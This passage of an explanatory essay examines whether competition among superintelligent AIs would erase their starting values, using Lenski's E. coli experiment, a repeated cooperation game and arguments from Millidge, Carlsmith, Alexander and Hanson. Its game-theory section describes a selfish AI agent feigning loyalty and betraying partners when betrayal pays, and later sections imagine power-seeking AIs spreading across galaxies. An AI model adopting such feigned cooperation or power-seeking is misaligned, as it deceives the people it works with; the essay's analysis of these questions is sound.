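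The twelve populations changed in many of the same ways. All of them evolved faster growth and larger cells, and all lost the ability to live on ribose, a sugar their food doesn't contain. Mutations often occurred in the same few genes, though the exact changes were seldom the same. After 50,000 generations, the bacteria grew about 70% faster, on average, than the ancestor when the two competed directly. They were still improving, so selection can continue for a very long time even in a constant environment.

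Other changes occurred in only some populations. Six of the twelve evolved much higher mutation rates. After more than 30,000 generations, one flask turned unusually cloudy because its bacteria had begun to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in every flask from the start and that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. That population became several times larger. A minority that still lived on glucose survived beside the citrate-eaters for roughly another 10,000 generations before dying out.

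Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski restarted the population from samples frozen at many points in its history, to test whether this was a rare accident that could have happened at any time. A few of the restarted populations evolved the ability to use citrate again, but only those from generation 20,000 or later. An earlier change, with no obvious connection to citrate, seems to have made the final step possible.

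Scott Minnich's group disputed how much this owed to history. In 2016 they reported dozens of citrate-using mutants that had appeared within 100 generations, some within 12, under conditions that strongly favored citrate use. They concluded that the conditions of Lenski's experiment had caused the long wait. Blount and Lenski replied that a trait can be easy to evolve under some conditions and depend on a lucky history under others. Both results are relevant to superintelligences, which could look for unused resources on purpose, as Minnich's group in effect did, instead of waiting for a suitable accident.

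Lenski's populations began almost identical, so their differences reflect chance, not different starts. Michael Travisano and colleagues tested different starts in 1995. They took one bacterium from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each, and moved all 36 to another sugar, maltose. At first, some grew on maltose far better than others. After 1,000 generations, selection had removed most of the effect of their different histories, and they grew almost equally well. Cell size, which had much less to do with success, still depended heavily on history and chance.

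If preferences behave the same way, competition erases the starting point's influence on preferences that strongly affect growth, but not on others. An agent that refuses to burn forests in a race for energy faces strong selection pressure, while one that would build round gardens instead of square ones long after the race faces almost none.

Chance still acts on preferences that don't affect growth. Suppose a fixed number of agents leave copies at random and gardeners start with 70% of the population. One side eventually takes over by luck, and the gardeners have exactly a 70% chance of being that side. With a million agents, this takes about 1.2 million generations on average. Each side's starting share therefore equals its expected final share, but is a poor predictor of its actual final share. In a population that size, a steady growth advantage well above one part in a million per generation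 would outweigh luck.

The comparison with bacteria is limited because superintelligences could trade, fight and copy each other's discoveries, while populations in separate flasks can't. Superintelligences could also foresee a better design and work towards it through several worse ones, which bacteria can't do. The experiment is most useful as a counterexample to both simple views, because the twelve populations all changed under the same selection but didn't all become the same.

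### Could cooperation be what wins?

Alexander expects competition to strip away everything humane. Millidge answered in his December 2025 keynote that humans and their values came out of that kind of competition. A group that cooperates beats the same number of individuals fighting one another, so selection produced affection and friendship. Curiosity and play are ways of exploring. Anger leads people to punish cheats, and envy makes it harder for one member to become powerful enough to ignore the rest. People then turned these drives into teachable ideas such as duty, honour and justice. Millidge expects many competing AIs to face similar problems and perhaps to find similar answers.

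His argument makes the starting point less important, because it suggests that many different beginnings lead to recognisable values. But he says this happens only under certain conditions, and he isn't sure that AIs would meet them:

| Condition | How it supports cooperative values | What could change among superintelligences |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Several agents can restrain any one of them | One could become stronger than all the rest together |
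| Gains from trade | Both sides benefit from a deal | Agents with one narrow goal each may have little to offer |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Better memories and longer lives would help |
| Some cheating is possible | Anger and honour have a job to do | Agents that can read one another's minds may not need them |
| Limited computing power | Simple rules such as "don't steal" save effort | Agents may be able to work out every case separately |

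Commenters on the talk objected that acting like a friend is different from being one. A friend cares about its partner for the partner's sake, while another agent might cooperate because cooperation currently gets it what it wants. The commenter who drew this distinction added that habits learned as a means to an end are easy to drop, just as someone can use one kind of appointment calendar for five years and abandon it the day a better one comes along.

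A repeated game shows when the difference appears. Each round, two agents earn 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they betray each other. If only one betrays, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. After each round, another round follows with probability w, and the partner never again cooperates with an agent that has betrayed it. Cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − w) on average, and betraying from the start earns 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating therefore earns more whenever w is above one half.

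If w is 0.9, cooperating earns 30 and betrayal 14, so a selfish agent behaves just like a loyal one. If w drops to 0.4, cooperating earns 5 and betrayal about 5.7, so the selfish agent betrays its partner while the loyal one still cooperates. As long as such drops occur and nobody can predict them, selection slightly favours the selfish agent.

This would change if agents could inspect one another's preferences before a round that everybody knows is the last. Two loyal agents would cooperate and earn 3 each. A selfish agent's partner would foresee the betrayal and protect itself, and both would earn 1. Loyal agents would therefore do better, and pretending to be loyal wouldn't help because partners could see the pretence. A selfish agent might respond by rewriting itself to be loyal, in which case loyalty would spread for selfish reasons but still be real afterwards. Millidge expects AIs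 to inspect one another far more easily than humans can, so this possibility has practical importance. But agents would be rewarded for keeping promises to those worth dealing with, which could leave out everyone too weak to offer anything.

Recognisable values might also take very different forms. One commenter thought evolution could have given tool-using animals social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Competition explains why both animals have legs for walking, but the kind of leg each has goes back to ancestors that lived more than 500 million years ago. Competition might likewise ensure that superintelligences cooperate, while their starting points determine how.

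The starting point could matter even more if agents merge. Millidge suggests that AIs could join into larger minds, much as single cells once joined into animals. A larger mind would need values that appeal to possible members, and values that attract members early could gain a growing advantage. He compares this to liberalism, which lets people with different beliefs work together, and whose societies outcompeted most others in the 18th and 19th centuries. A commenter added that a newcomer needn't share the larger mind's goals. If an agent that wants staples joins a mind that wants paperclips and brings 1% of the bargaining power, the merged mind could give staples a weight of 1% and paperclips 99%. Initial shares would then survive as weights inside a single agent, unless some of its parts began to multiply at the expense of the others, a danger Millidge calls mind cancer.

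### What a world of power-seekers might contain

Carlsmith thinks people may be too quick to assume that the world would be empty if selection kept favouring agents that value power and growth for their own sake. Agents that spread between galaxies have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit rivals, so they would probably be extremely intelligent and keep learning. A questioner suggested that a superintelligence might release a mindless blight in each galaxy it reached. Carlsmith accepted that this could happen, but thought a blight that had to fight clever opponents would need to be clever too.

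Carlsmith then asked how closely the things people value are tied to power. Consciousness might come with any mind that can model the world and itself, in which case competition can't remove it without removing the intelligence. Or efficient minds might do without it, as in Bostrom's scenario. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to say. Pleasure seems less secure to Carlsmith, although agents would still have preferences and might feel something when they satisfied them. Beauty sometimes follows from good design, as in a gazelle, but he doesn't find missiles beautiful and thinks factories are only fairly good. Cooperation would probably survive in some form because it is useful, but that doesn't give the strong a reason to be kind to the weak.

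A competitive world might also be less monotonous than one a single agent had filled with paperclips. If strategies keep changing in response to one another, it could contain something like an ecosystem, with an enormous variety of creatures, though there would also be wars.

We can't tell from this how much of each would survive. Carlsmith worries more generally that two things can go together for a long time and then stop doing so once there is strong pressure on only one of them. Today's intelligent animals may all be conscious because evolution had only brains to work with. Competition among designed minds would draw on a much larger range of possible designs.

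### Whether it would be good

People who agree about what survives can still disagree about whether to welcome it, and more evidence about evolution wouldn't settle that disagreement. Hanson can accept descendants with unfamiliar tastes because he has fairly modest wishes about what they value and fears that a central ruler able to stop the changes would stagnate or fail. Alexander wants art, love and philosophy to continue even if nothing that exists later would miss them.

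One commenter on Millidge's talk used companies as an example. Companies have reputations, keep agreements and form alliances, which is useful to the people they serve. But the commenter doesn't care about companies for their own sake and would regard a world containing nothing else as dead. Another pointed out that humans cooperate mostly with those of similar power, and that their treatment of other animals isn't encouraging. A participant who defended the talk agreed that competition doesn't reliably produce goodness, and claimed only that it can, as it did in human evolution.

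The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin saw evolution as a movement towards God, and so believed that what wins and what is good eventually coincide. Carlsmith rejects this, along with the idea that power is good in itself. He compares a world of power-seekers to nature as it is now, which some people love and others find horrifying. He thinks such a world might turn out all right, but is likely enough to be very bad that nobody should simply let it happen, even though holding competition back also has serious dangers.
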